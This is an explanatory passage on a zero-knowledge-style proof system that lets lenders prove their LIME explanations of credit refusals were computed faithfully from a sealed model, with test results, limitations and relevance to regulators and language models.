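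The system also limits the lender's freedom to pick a convenient random sample. LIME's explanation depends on the similar cases it generates, which the system determines from two random numbers. The lender commits to one before it sees the application, and the applicant supplies the other. To save computation, the proof only checks that the lender's linear formula is the best fit, rather than repeating the fitting.

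Yadav and colleagues tested the system on neural networks and random forests with three standard datasets. For neural networks and standard LIME, creating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and the proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes. At 1.5 minutes each, creating proofs for 10,000 refusals one after another would take 250 hours of server time, which a bank could afford. The applicant's part, checking the proof, took at most 0.12 seconds.

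The proof guarantees that the lender followed the method, but the method may be poor. LIME's weights depend heavily on how the analyst defines "near", and a lender could seal a setting that tends to give harmless reasons. Even with a valid proof, the inputs may have been wrong, or a knockout rule outside the model may have caused the refusal. A regulator that can obtain the model under Article 58 of the GDPR can recalculate the explanation itself, so the proof is more useful to applicants and consumer groups, who lack that power.

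The tests did not include a language model. Each proof would probably take far more computing for a model with billions of parameters, and LIME would have to run the model on many altered versions of the application. For now, a regulator investigating a language model's refusal of an application would do better to require a seal in advance, from the supplier if necessary, and to run its own test cases on the sealed version.
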